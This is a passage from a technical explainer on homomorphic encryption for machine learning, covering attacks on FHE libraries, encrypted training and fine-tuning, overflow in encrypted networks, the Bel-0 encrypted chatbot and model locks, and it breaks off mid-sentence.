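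Exact schemes are safer but can still be vulnerable. Zellic's *The security and pitfalls of fully homomorphic encryption* describes practical attacks that recover keys from several established libraries, including SEAL, OpenFHE and TFHE-rs, if the attacker has slightly more power than the usual game allows. One method is to provoke decryption errors. In the toy scheme, an attacker who knows that the first message is 3 could multiply its ciphertext by 12 and see the correct answer, 4 (36 wraps round at 8). Multiplying by 13 should give 7, but gives 0. The noise must therefore be at least 64/13 and less than 64/12, so it is 5, which again gives the attacker an equation without noise.

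Exact schemes can address this by making such errors extremely rare. Zama's fast bootstrapping fails with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. *Let’s Talk How TFHE Became Practical*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, lists security in the stricter game among the default properties of Zama's TFHE-rs library.

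## Training a network under homomorphic encryption

Running a trained network on an encrypted image takes one pass through its layers, and the server can leave the weights unencrypted. Training takes many thousands of passes, and the weights become encrypted after the first update because they then depend on the encrypted images. The server therefore has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Each update also starts from the previous result, so the server must repeatedly refresh the weights by bootstrapping.

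*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that does all of this on a graphics processor. It uses CKKS to train a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST.

### One encrypted gradient step

The network has 196 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit shrunk to 14 by 14, followed by 32 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, six of which are padding. The owner encrypts the images, the labels and the random starting weights, and uploads them with the evaluation keys. The server then repeats these steps for each mini-batch of 48 images:

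1. **Pack the mini-batch.** The first 64 slots of a ciphertext hold the first pixel of every image, the next 64 hold the second pixel, and so on. With 48 images, 16 of every 64 slots stay empty. Rotating by 64 places lines up each pixel with the next one without mixing the images.
2. **Multiply by the weights.** The server stores a weight matrix by its diagonals. Suppose the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and an image has the pixels 5 and 6. The diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3). Multiplying the first by (5, 6) gives (5, 24), and multiplying the second by the rotated image, (6, 5), gives (12, 15). They add up to (17, 39), the correct weighted sums.
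3. **Apply the activation.** The server computes z² + z in place of ReLU, which takes one multiplication. A sum of 0.5 becomes 0.75.
4. **Compute the error.** The server subtracts the encrypted label from the output. If the output is 0.7 and the label is 1, the error is −0.3.
5. **Transpose the weights and send the error back.** This needs the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the rows are (1, 3) and (2, 4). The diagonals are now (1, 4) and (3, 2), so the server only has to rotate the second one, which uses up no levels. If a hidden neuron feeds the output through a weight of 0.4, its share of the error is −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. The slope of z² + z at 0.5 is 2, which makes this −0.24.
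6. **Average the gradients.** The server multiplies −0.24 by the input pixel, say 0.5, to get this image's gradient, −0.12. Six rotations and additions combine the 64 slots, and a mask of zeros elsewhere picks out the total.
7. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average gradient of −0.12, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.212. The server also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous change.
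8. **Bootstrap.** The server packs the weights and the momentum into a few ciphertexts and refreshes them when too few levels remain for another update.

Only the owner has the secret key, so the server can't read the trained weights and can use the model only to produce more ciphertexts. The server knows the network's layout, the number of images, the learning rate and the timing of every operation. The design assumes an honest-but-curious server and doesn't check its work.

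### The November 2026 run

Mihara first trained the network for one pass over 4,800 images (100 updates) on a CPU limited to 12 threads, and then on an RTX 4090 GPU.

| | Processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per update | 142.4 s | 2.67 s |
| Bootstrapping within each update | 55.4 s | 1.86 s |
| Training, 100 updates | 14,268 s | 293 s |
| Training, setup and testing | 14,325 s | 352 s |
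| Test accuracy | 81.92% | 81.92% |

The graphics card made training 49 times faster, or 41 times faster with setup and testing included. All 6,832 trained parameters were identical on both machines. The network's plaintext counterpart scored 81.91%.

Bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertexts, took 70% of each update on the graphics card but only 39% on the processor, where the rest of the gradient step took longer. It accounts for about a third of the key switches in an update, and these need more computation than the others because bootstrapping works with a larger modulus. An earlier version of the program ran everything except bootstrapping on the graphics card and needed 56.6 seconds per update, almost all of it for bootstrapping. Most of the speed-up therefore depended on moving bootstrapping to the card as well.

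A longer run made ten passes over the same 4,800 images, with 1,000 updates and 4,000 bootstraps. It took 2,967 seconds (49 minutes) and reached 90.35% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, compared with 90.41% for the plaintext version. The difference is negligible, although Mihara tried only one set of starting weights. The largest difference between an encrypted weight and its plaintext counterpart grew from 0.0007 after 100 updates to 0.0066 after 1,000, so a much longer run might need more precision.

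Encryption makes this training more than 4,000 times slower, by a rough estimate that favours the encrypted version. The encrypted run made ten passes over 4,800 images in 2,967 seconds, processing about 16 images per second. Without encryption, processing an image once takes about 14,000 multiplications: 6,784 to compute the outputs, as many again for the gradients, and 512 to send the error back. The whole run would need about 680 million multiplications, which a laptop managing only a billion per second would finish in 0.7 seconds.

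The 90% accuracy is due more to the small training set than to the encryption. The unencrypted network reached 95.0% after 50 passes over all 60,000 MNIST images. At 16 images per second, the same training under encryption would take about 51 hours.

A different batch size might shorten the training time. On the ordinary processor, the ten-pass run took 40.6 hours with batches of 48 and 20.0 hours with batches of 64, with practically the same accuracy (90.36%). A batch that leaves slots empty needs an extra mask, which uses up a level, so the server had to refresh the weights after every update instead of every second one.

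### Other ways to train on ciphertexts

Pirillo and Colombo (2025), in *ReBoot*, had already used CKKS to train networks without the owner's help. They attach a small classifier to each hidden layer and adjust the layer according to that classifier's error. Because errors never propagate back through the whole network, a deep network needs fewer levels than it would with ordinary backpropagation. With one hidden layer, an update uses 8 levels and bootstrapping uses another 16. With three hidden layers, an update uses 13 levels.

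Bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time in ReBoot, and memory use peaked at 76 GB for the smallest network and 214 GB for the largest. The reported MNIST accuracies, from 94.6% to 96.8%, come from running the same algorithm without encryption. Pirillo and Colombo justify this by showing that encrypted and unencrypted training gave the same accuracy on MNIST, but they compared the two only for the smallest network.

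Mihara ran ReBoot's published code on the same processor, with 28-by-28 images. ReBoot took 3.6 seconds per image, while Mihara's own program took 3.0 seconds with batches of 32 and 1.6 seconds with batches of 64. With batches of 64, Mihara's program was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than ReBoot. The two programs also differ in security. ReBoot's target is 128 bits of security, but Mihara estimates 121 to 122 for the published code, because its secret key has only 192 non-zero entries out of 65,536. The attacks behind that estimate would need an impossible amount of memory, so the shortfall poses little practical danger.

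TFHE suits training less well because it usually handles one value at a time. In *Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri (2024) encrypted every bit of every number separately and built addition and multiplication out of logic gates. Their software sends the output error directly to each layer through fixed random weights, which keeps the integers from growing too large during the backward pass.

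Colombo and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 100 parameters on 50 pictures of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Three passes took 13,140 minutes, or just over nine days, which is about 290,000 times as long as the 2.75 seconds needed without encryption. The encrypted and unencrypted weights were identical, and both networks were 91.9% accurate. Splitting the images between two machines and averaging the weights halved the time but reduced accuracy to 86.7%. They estimated that an ordinary run on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, would take 1.5 × 10¹¹ minutes, or about 285,000 years.

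Montero, Frery and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE*, made TFHE much faster by quantising the weights, gradients, activations and errors to 4 bits. Small integers allow table lookups in place of chains of gates. Even multiplication becomes two lookups, because

a × b = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

The product ab equals ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)². For a = 3 and b = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The server adds and subtracts the ciphertexts and looks up the squares in a table.

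The table shows the results for networks with one hidden layer and for logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. The first dataset describes 569 breast tumours, and the second has 46,582 records on infant mortality.

| Dataset and model | Encrypted | Unencrypted, 32-bit | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, logistic regression | 98.25% | 99.12% | 0.23 hours |
| Tumours, hidden layer | 98.25% | 99.12% | 2.9 hours |
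| Mortality, logistic regression | 90.09% | 90.47% | 25.5 hours |
| Mortality, hidden layer | 87.25% | 90.44% | 72.8 hours |

Using 4-bit numbers lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and the encrypted network did worse than encrypted logistic regression, which was almost three times as fast. These times also don't include bootstrapping the weights between updates. Instead, the owner decrypts and re-encrypts the weights after every mini-batch of eight records, so the owner's computer has to stay online.

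For a rough comparison, this table gives the time each design needs for one training example. The networks and machines differ.

| Design | Parameters | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues, TFHE on single bits | fewer than 100 | 5,256 |
| Montero and colleagues, TFHE on 4-bit numbers | 930 | 19 |
| Pirillo and Colombo, CKKS | about 25,000 | 3.6 |
| Mihara, CKKS on a processor | 6,832 | 3.0 |
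| Mihara, CKKS on a graphics card | 6,832 | 0.06 |

Most of these networks are far too small for photographs or X-rays. One workaround is to train only the last part of a larger network. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) starts with RegNet, a public image network, and freezes its weights. The data owner can run RegNet on the unencrypted images and encrypt only the features it outputs. The server then trains a small network with two hidden layers on the encrypted features.

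Classifiers normally end with softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax is hard to compute under encryption, so Chiang instead gives each class its own yes-or-no probability using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that a polynomial can approximate. This approach relies on the public network's features suiting the owner's images, and features learned from holiday photographs, for example, may not help detect a hairline fracture.

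Training a deep network from start to finish under homomorphic encryption is not yet feasible. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* is a step towards it, but covers only running a network on large encrypted batches. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, took 8.86 seconds per image in batches of 512 and used 99 GB of memory. At that speed, computing the outputs for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once would take about five days. Propagating the errors back through the network usually takes about twice as much computation as producing the outputs, so one training pass over the images would take roughly two weeks. Such networks normally need dozens of passes.

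### Fine-tuning a language model

An owner who is adapting a public language model doesn't need to encrypt its weights. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) use this fact to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta whose billion weights would otherwise seem too many to train under encryption.

Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and D:

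y = Wx + UDx

A 2,048 by 2,048 W has 4.2 million weights, while U and D together have only 32,768 with the settings used here. Training adjusts only the weights in U and D.

The owner encrypts x and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by the readable W and returns the result. The owner decrypts the result, adds UDx, applies the non-linear functions and encrypts the input for the next layer. The private adapters U and D and all readable text stay on the owner's computer. Since the owner re-encrypts the data at every layer, the server never has to bootstrap or multiply two ciphertexts.

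The server works on 8-bit integers, and the choice of scale mattered a great deal. Frery and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct text and is 1 at best.

| Number format | Perplexity after 2,500 updates |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.2381 |
| 8-bit, separate scales for each token and each output channel | 1.2391 |
| 8-bit, one fixed scale for each whole array | 33.4 |

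A fixed scale fails because gradients change size during training and soon overflow or round to zero. All the formats set the zero-point to 0 so that the server doesn't have to compute several extra sums under encryption.

These results come from training with quantised but unencrypted numbers. The comparison with encrypted training covers only five updates, during which the two loss curves almost coincided. One update on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds, or 216 seconds per token, on a laptop's graphics processor. At that rate, 2,500 updates would take 100 days. The work can be split efficiently among many servers, but the laptop could probably have fine-tuned this model without encryption in minutes or hours. The method makes more sense for a model too large for the owner's machine.

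### Encrypting only the updates

Hospitals that can each train a network on their own machines can use federated learning, which takes less computation than training on encrypted data. They share only the changes to the weights. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from these updates, so the hospitals encrypt the updates with a homomorphic scheme. If three hospitals' updates change a weight by 5, −2 and 3 steps, a server adds the ciphertexts and returns an encryption of 6. The hospitals decrypt this, divide by three and apply a change of 2 steps before the next round.

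The server only adds encrypted updates, so it needs no bootstrapping, ReLU substitute or encrypted gradient step. Addition in an exact scheme does not reduce accuracy, so any loss comes from quantising the updates beforehand.

Quantisation greatly reduces the amount of data to send. Frery and colleagues cite BatchCrypt, a federated system from 2020 that uses Paillier, an older scheme that can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them. A typical Paillier ciphertext is 512 bytes long and holds 2,048 bits of data. Suppose 16 hospitals send 8-bit updates. The sum of 16 such numbers can need 12 bits, so about 170 fit in one ciphertext without overlapping. For a network with a million weights, packing them this way reduces each hospital's upload from 512 MB, with one update per ciphertext, to about 3 MB, or 2 MB with 4-bit updates.

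Paillier encryption is slow and puts much of the work on the participants. Frery and colleagues point to evidence that packed lattice ciphertexts use much less time and bandwidth. Lattice encryption is also safer for updates that must stay secret for decades, because a large quantum computer could break Paillier.

Participants who fine-tune a language model together can reduce the overhead of encryption by encrypting only some parameters. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), they negotiate which of the adapter's parameters to encrypt, and the server combines the rest unencrypted. This approach depends on correctly judging which parameters would reveal private data.

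Encrypting updates protects the hospitals from the server, but much less from each other. If they all share one decryption key, any hospital that obtains another's ciphertexts can read them. With two participants, each can calculate the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. Every hospital also ends up with a readable copy of the model, so this approach suits partners who want to share the result.

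### Tuning a model that the server cannot see

A server that trains a network on encrypted data can't tell whether the network is improving or producing nonsense. In ordinary training, an engineer watches the error and stops the run if something goes wrong.

In Mihara's unencrypted tests on a breast-cancer dataset, the network reached 96.4% when the software scaled each measurement to a fixed range. Training failed in all ten runs when the software used another standard method, which centres the measurements on zero and divides by their spread. The activation z² + z squares its input, so a few large values can quickly make the network's other values grow out of control. Without encryption, the failure is obvious within minutes, but a server training on ciphertexts could finish the job, and charge for it, before the owner found out.

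The same tests show that choosing the length of training in advance can reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 96.4% after 100 passes, but the best pass averaged 99.3%. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because Mihara picked the best pass using the test results. Even so, an engineer who could watch the accuracy on separate validation images would probably have stopped earlier and got a better model.

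Colombo and colleagues devised a way for a server to compare models without seeing how accurate they are. The server trains several networks with different settings and counts each one's correct answers under encryption. It then computes an encrypted switch for each network, which is 1 for the most accurate and 0 for the rest. It multiplies each network's weights by its switch and adds the results, which gives the weights of the most accurate network, still encrypted.

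In the test, four settings gave validation accuracies between 84.4% and 92.2%, and the server correctly selected the best. Selection took 20 seconds, but training took nearly three and a half days for each setting. An engineer who could see the accuracies would have stopped training the weaker ones early, but the server has to train all four to the end.

The owner can help by decrypting results during training. In Montero and colleagues' design, the owner gets the weights after every mini-batch and can stop training when the accuracy levels off. The owner therefore can't just upload the data and come back later for a finished model. With CKKS, the owner also has to be careful about passing decrypted results back to the server, because those results can reveal the key.

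Before encryption, the owner also has to clean the data and make sure that every value lies within the range the software is designed for, which is −1 to 1 in Montero and colleagues' system. The server can't detect that a scanner produced 300 blank images, that one hospital recorded heights in inches, or that a patient appears twice under different diagnoses. It can't detect deliberately poisoned images either.

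Colombo and colleagues motivate their work with a hospital that lacks both the computers and the expertise to train a model. Encrypted training can let the hospital use someone else's computers, but much of the expert work still has to be done on readable data. The networks that a server can currently train from scratch under encryption are also so small that the hospital could train them on a laptop in seconds. The case for encrypted training is stronger when several hospitals want to pool records that they may not show each other. Montero and colleagues' method can combine such data, but the hospitals would still have to agree on who holds the key, and Mihara's system assumes a single trusted owner.

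## Running a quantised network under homomorphic encryption

Developers usually train a network on readable data and use homomorphic encryption only to run it, which takes far less computation than training under encryption. Each layer multiplies inputs by weights, and what the encryption protects depends on whether the inputs, the weights or both are encrypted.

### Inputs, weights or both

| Encrypted | Who can read the weights | Who can read the inputs | Typical multiplication |
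|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | The server | The client | Ciphertext by readable weight |
| Weights only | The model's owner | Whoever runs the network | Readable input by ciphertext, then two ciphertexts in later encrypted layers |
| Both | The model's owner | The client | Two ciphertexts |

Most systems encrypt only the inputs. Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014), in *Crypto-Nets*, proposed this for patients' medical files. The client decrypts the prediction but never receives the model. According to *HE-MAN* (2023), a tool for running networks this way, the client learns only what the encryption settings give away, such as the largest number of multiplications or the expected range of the inputs. (A client who collects enough answers can still copy the model.)

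The server can usually read every weight. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) states this as an assumption, because the company that runs the server normally owns the model too. But if a hospital uploads its own fracture detector to a rented server and then sends encrypted X-rays, the provider can copy the detector even though it can't read the X-rays.

### Encrypted weights and readable inputs

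Giving someone a detector can also expose its training images. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) describes an attack on networks adapted from a public model by training a new last layer (two small layers in one experiment) on a few private images. The attacker has the finished weights and knows the training method and the general kind of image, but has none of the private images. The attacker trains 2.56 million imitation classifiers on small sets of similar images, then trains another network to reconstruct one of a classifier's training images from its weights.

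With ten private images, the attack produced a close match to one of them in 43% of attempts on handwritten digits, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on photographs of faces. Only 1% of attempts would have met the threshold for a close match by chance when compared with an unrelated set of images. With 40 private images, the rates fell to about 5%, so the danger is greatest for very small datasets, such as scans of a rare disease. Differential privacy could stop the attack, but on digits and CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with ten images and by just over 10 points with 40 images.

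The paper now has the title *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*. In the reverse arrangement, the owner encrypts the weights and whoever runs the network supplies readable inputs. This suits an adapted public model, because only the new last layer contains anything private. EfficientNet-B0, the public network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, passes 1,280 features to its last layer, which needs 12,800 weights for ten classes. They all fit into one CKKS ciphertext with 16,384 slots. A clinic could use such a model as follows:

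1. The clinic runs the public layers on a readable image at normal speed.
2. It multiplies the encrypted weights by the 1,280 features and adds up the products with about a dozen rotations, which gives ten encrypted scores.
3. It sends the scores to the model's owner, who decrypts them and returns the most likely label.

This requires no bootstrapping and no multiplication of two ciphertexts, so it adds little computation. It protects the owner, and the people in the training data, from the clinic. The patient's image never leaves the clinic, but the owner learns the diagnosis.

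The clinic could hide the diagnosis from the owner by adding a secret random number to each encrypted score and subtracting it after decryption. But the clinic would then have exact scores, and because it also knows the features, it could work out the whole layer by solving the linear equations from 1,281 such answers. The owner must therefore choose between protecting the weights and letting the clinic keep its results private.

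The owner also has to be online for every prediction, which rules out an offline phone app. Computation and storage rise steeply if private training has changed the whole network, because every layer after the first then multiplies two ciphertexts, and at 300 bytes per value, a network with 25 million weights takes up 7.5 GB. A rented server can read the patients' images it receives, so this arrangement is unsuitable for a hospital that distrusts its provider.

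Encrypting both the model's weights and its inputs hides them from the server, but a client with the key can read any encrypted weights it obtains, and a model owner with the key can read any encrypted inputs it obtains. *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology* (2023) describes a design that gives the key to protected hardware inside the server, which decrypts the result. Encrypting both weights and inputs is feasible for very small models. *fhe-llm-demo*, a question-answering demonstration that encrypts both, has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and answers 20 questions that it has memorised.

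### How many bits a sum needs

When only the inputs are encrypted, multiplying them by weights is fairly cheap. In TFHE, most of the cost comes from the lookup tables that follow, and it depends on how large the sums can get. A sum of 4-bit numbers can need far more than 4 bits:

| | 4-bit network | 2-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 to 15 | 0 to 3 |
| Weights | −8 to 7 | −2 to 1 |
| Largest product, ignoring the sign | 15 × 8 = 120 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
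| Largest sum of 784 products | 94,080 | 4,704 |
| Signed bits needed | 18 | 14 |

Storing 94,080 takes 17 bits, which can represent values up to 131,071, and the sign takes one more. In general, the required width is roughly the number of input bits, plus the number of weight bits, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs. Here that is 4 + 4 + 9.6 = 17.6, which rounds up to 18.

Each extra bit doubles the length of a TFHE lookup table, so an exact table for the 4-bit network would need 262,144 entries, 16 times as many as for the 2-bit network and far more than is practical. The designer can use fewer bits for inputs and weights, but this usually reduces accuracy. Removing connections also helps, but cutting the 784 inputs to 98 saves only three bits.

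A designer might also save bits by running some sample images through the network, noting the largest sum, and reserving just enough bits for that. The worst case almost never happens, because a sum reaches 94,080 in size only if every input is 15 and every weight is −8. If the inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 15 and the weights evenly from −7 to 7, a typical sum would be only about 1,000 in size.

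### Overflow

A sum that exceeds its allotted range overflows. For example, 14 signed bits cover −8,192 to 8,191, so a sum of 9,000 wraps round to 9,000 − 16,384 = −7,384. ReLU then replaces this with 0, so a neuron responding strongly to a fracture would output no signal. The server can't detect the error, and the client receives a ciphertext that looks normal.

The designer can easily rule out overflow in a single integer layer because the weights are known. Suppose a neuron's positive weights add up to 1,200 and its negative weights to −1,300. With inputs from 0 to 15, the sum must lie between −19,500 and 18,000, so 16 bits are always enough. This is two bits fewer than the general worst case, and it does not depend on sample images.

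In CKKS, overflow means that a value falls outside the range where the polynomial replacing ReLU is accurate. Njungle and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 59 and scale the values to lie between −1 and 1. For an input of 1.1, a standard polynomial of this kind returns a number on the order of a million instead of 1.1. The next layer multiplies this number by its weights and passes the results to more polynomials.

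Designers of CKKS networks also tend to set the ranges from sample images, but valid images very close to ordinary ones can exceed those ranges. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such images. By making small changes to ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the program corrupted the output for up to 47% of them. The changes were deliberate, so this figure is not a failure rate for normal use.

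Their remedy is to replace the sampled ranges with proven ones:

1. The designer specifies which inputs are allowed, for example images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Software computes limits that each neuron can never exceed. In the simplest version of this idea, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from two such pixels must lie between −2 and 3.
3. The software fits a polynomial to the activation function over that range and calculates its largest possible error.
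4. It takes this error into account in the limits for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network.

No allowed input can cause an overflow in the resulting encrypted network, and there is a guaranteed limit on how far its output can differ from the original network's.

Proven ranges tend to be wider than sampled ones because they must also cover inputs that never occur in use. A polynomial of the same degree is less accurate over a wider range. Kern and colleagues recover some of the accuracy by fitting a separate polynomial to each neuron instead of one to a whole layer. This reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7 in one comparison, and they report no noticeable increase in the size of the encrypted computation. They also prove that smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is similar to ReLU, give smaller errors as the degree grows. The method handles fully connected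 and convolutional layers, which is enough for many image networks but not for the attention layers of a language model.

### Rounding, table lookup and training

A network can tolerate the loss of a sum's lowest bits much better than the loss of its highest. Ku, Liu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Encrypted Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, use this to run larger networks with a close relative of TFHE. For each neuron, the server does the following:

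1. **Add.** It multiplies the encrypted inputs by the integer weights and adds the products, in ciphertexts with room for 16-bit numbers.
2. **Round.** It shrinks the ciphertext's modulus from 2³⁵ to 4,096. Since 65,536 possible values now have to share 4,096 places, this rounds the sum to a multiple of 16.
3. **Look up.** It bootstraps with a table that applies ReLU and multiplies by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.002, a sum of 12,000 becomes 24, which is small enough to feed into the next layer.
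4. **Restore.** It converts the result back to the original modulus and key.

The scaling adds almost no computation, because the server has to use the table for ReLU anyway. But rounding and bootstrapping both add noise. By the paper's calculation, an output that should be 40 is typically about 3 too high or too low.

To save time, Ku and colleagues also use a simple kind of table that works for only half the 16-bit range, from −16,384 to 16,384. Outside that range, the table returns the negative of the entry 32,768 away. Before scaling, a sum of 20,000 therefore comes out as 0, and −20,000 comes out as −12,768 instead of 0. They measure 128 training images to choose scale factors that keep every sum inside the range. They say this avoids overflow, but Kern and colleagues criticise this kind of sampling, and an unusual image could still produce a sum outside the range.

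In quantisation-aware training, the software keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses a rounded copy to compute the network's answers. Suppose the precise weight is 0.374 and the rounding step is 0.01, so the network uses 0.37. If training increases the precise weight by 0.002, it becomes 0.376 and the network now uses 0.38. Small corrections can therefore accumulate even when each is smaller than the rounding step.

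Ku and colleagues use a variant that prepares the network for encryption noise. They first quantise a trained network and estimate how much noise each activation will pick up. They then continue training from the full-precision weights, adding random noise of that size after every ReLU, and quantise the network again. The table shows the effect on image networks on CIFAR-10. VGG6 and VGG9 are small versions of an older design. A finer bootstrapping setting makes bootstrapping slower but less noisy.

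| Network and setting | Unencrypted | Encrypted, before tuning | Encrypted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG6-32, coarse | 85.6% | 58% | 75.6% |
| VGG6-32, fine | 85.6% | 81.8% | 85% |
| VGG9, fine | 91.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy without slowing the encrypted network. Tuning VGG9 took 78 minutes on one graphics card, and the owner has to do it only once. The finer setting helped VGG6-32 even more but increased the time per image on an ordinary processor from 638 to 803 seconds.

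### Accuracy and speed on images

FHEON uses CKKS, so Njungle and colleagues did not have to quantise their networks to small integers. They ran everything on a desktop computer with a 12-core processor.

| System and network | Dataset | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Time per image | Hardware | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues, VGG9 | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 30 s | Seven H100 graphics processors | 19.6 GB |
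| FHEON, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.2% | 403 s | 12-core processor | 20.4 GB |
| FHEON, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 85.8% | 2,232 s | 12-core processor | 42.3 GB |
| FHEON, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 76.5% | 74.4% | 1,594 s | 12-core processor | 25.6 GB |
| FHEON, LeNet-5 | MNIST | 98.8% | 98.5% | 13 s | 12-core processor | 4.2 GB |

The encrypted networks are almost as accurate as the unencrypted ones, but some of these comparisons used too few images to be precise. Ku and colleagues tested VGG9 on 10,000 encrypted images. Njungle and colleagues tested ResNet-20 on 560 and VGG-16 on only 120, presumably because each image took so long. Chance could move the result by about two percentage points in either direction with 560 images, and by about six with 120. The measured loss for ResNet-20 was 0.6 points, so the true loss could be zero, or two or three points.

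The times are also not a fair comparison of the two schemes, because the hardware is so different. VGG9 took 765 seconds instead of 30 on a single RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics card. Ku and colleagues compare their 30 seconds with the 53 seconds of DaCapo, a CKKS system with an accuracy of 93.8%, but concede that their system is slower than DaCapo on the RTX 3090. On MNIST, a much easier test, their two-layer network took 4.5 milliseconds per image on the seven H100s and was 96.5% accurate.

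Bootstrapping took nearly all the time in this system. On four RTX 4090 cards, VGG9 took 85 seconds per image, and the weighted sums accounted for at most two of those seconds. Removing activations should therefore speed up the network more than removing weights.

ResNet-20 needs about 41 million multiplications per image. Without encryption, a processor that managed only a billion per second would finish in 0.04 seconds. FHEON takes 403 seconds, roughly 10,000 times as long. FHEON is still a large improvement on a CKKS system from 2022, which took 2,271 seconds and more than 512 GB of memory for the same kind of network. Little of that gain came from FHEON, since a rival program from 2024 took 410 seconds and 21.8 GB when Njungle and colleagues ran it on their own computer. FHEON's main advantage is that developers can assemble different networks from its ready-made layers.

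A hospital with many images can also process them in batches. The encrypted ResNet-20 described earlier averaged 8.86 seconds per image in a batch of 512, but it returned no results until the whole batch finished, after about 75 minutes.

### Bel-0, an encrypted language model

Language models are harder to run under encryption. CKKS has to approximate the softmax in their attention layers and the square roots in their normalisation steps, and the models repeat the whole computation for each token they generate. In a 2026 tutorial, Lim and colleagues judged that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment".

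On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of an encrypted chatbot. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that the chatbot runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. It reportedly starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

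*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS at a stated security level of 128 bits and keeps the model's original weights. All 32 layers and the choice of the next token run under encryption, so the user's device doesn't have to decrypt the scores and reply after every token. The system is meant to hide the prompt and the answer, and the weights need no protection because anyone can download them. A company running a secret model this way on rented machines would still have to trust whoever controls the machines.

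De Poorter calls Bel-0 "much slower" than the same model without encryption but gives no ratio. Memory speed sets a rough upper limit on how fast the unencrypted model could run. The weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, and a single B200 can read about 8,000 GB per second, so it could produce at most 500 tokens per second for one user. Real software doesn't reach that limit, but Bel-0 is probably still at least a hundred times slower than the unencrypted model, on eight times as many processors.

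Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the preview's speed more exactly, as 1.7 tokens per second. A prompt can contain at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The model stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and answer, and in encrypted form these take up a lot of graphics memory. Bel-0 can't use earlier questions as context, and it serves one user at a time, so eight expensive processors together produce only about 6,000 tokens per hour. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could eventually get 2,800 tokens per dollar, but it doesn't offer this yet.

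The preview also keeps nothing secret, because all users share one secret key and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can decrypt it. Belfort's chat page still tells users that "only you can read the answer", though it also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

Belfort chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for every secret key. Testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, so the design does not require a shared key. But each user would then have to upload 45 GB once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, a request with a 100-token answer needs only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

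Even with separate keys, the server would see when a user sends a request, from which address and how large it is. It could also run a cheaper model than it promised, and the user would have no proof of which model ran. As Belfort points out, ordinary cloud services don't offer such proof either, but their users don't lose as much speed.

De Poorter recommends Bel-0 for summarising and classifying documents rather than for live conversation. Its low speed matters less for work that can run overnight, but its prompts are limited to 128 tokens, or about 100 words of English. That is enough for a short note about a patient but not for most documents that anyone would want to summarise.

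## Encrypting or locking part of the weights on a user's device

With a model lock, the owner alters some of the weights, or trains the network in an unusual way, so that a copy gives useless answers to anyone without a key. This is a compromise between running the network under homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow on a phone, and encrypting the whole model file, which protects the weights only until an app decrypts it. Undoing the alteration should take less work than decrypting the whole file, and some locks never leave the whole correct model in memory.

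### Changing a few influential weights

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, designed a lock for chips that store weights and multiply by them in the same place. The memory in these chips keeps its contents without power, so a thief can read the weights from a device that is switched off. Decrypting every weight at each start would be slow, and every rewrite wears out the memory a little. Their lock therefore changes as few weights as possible:

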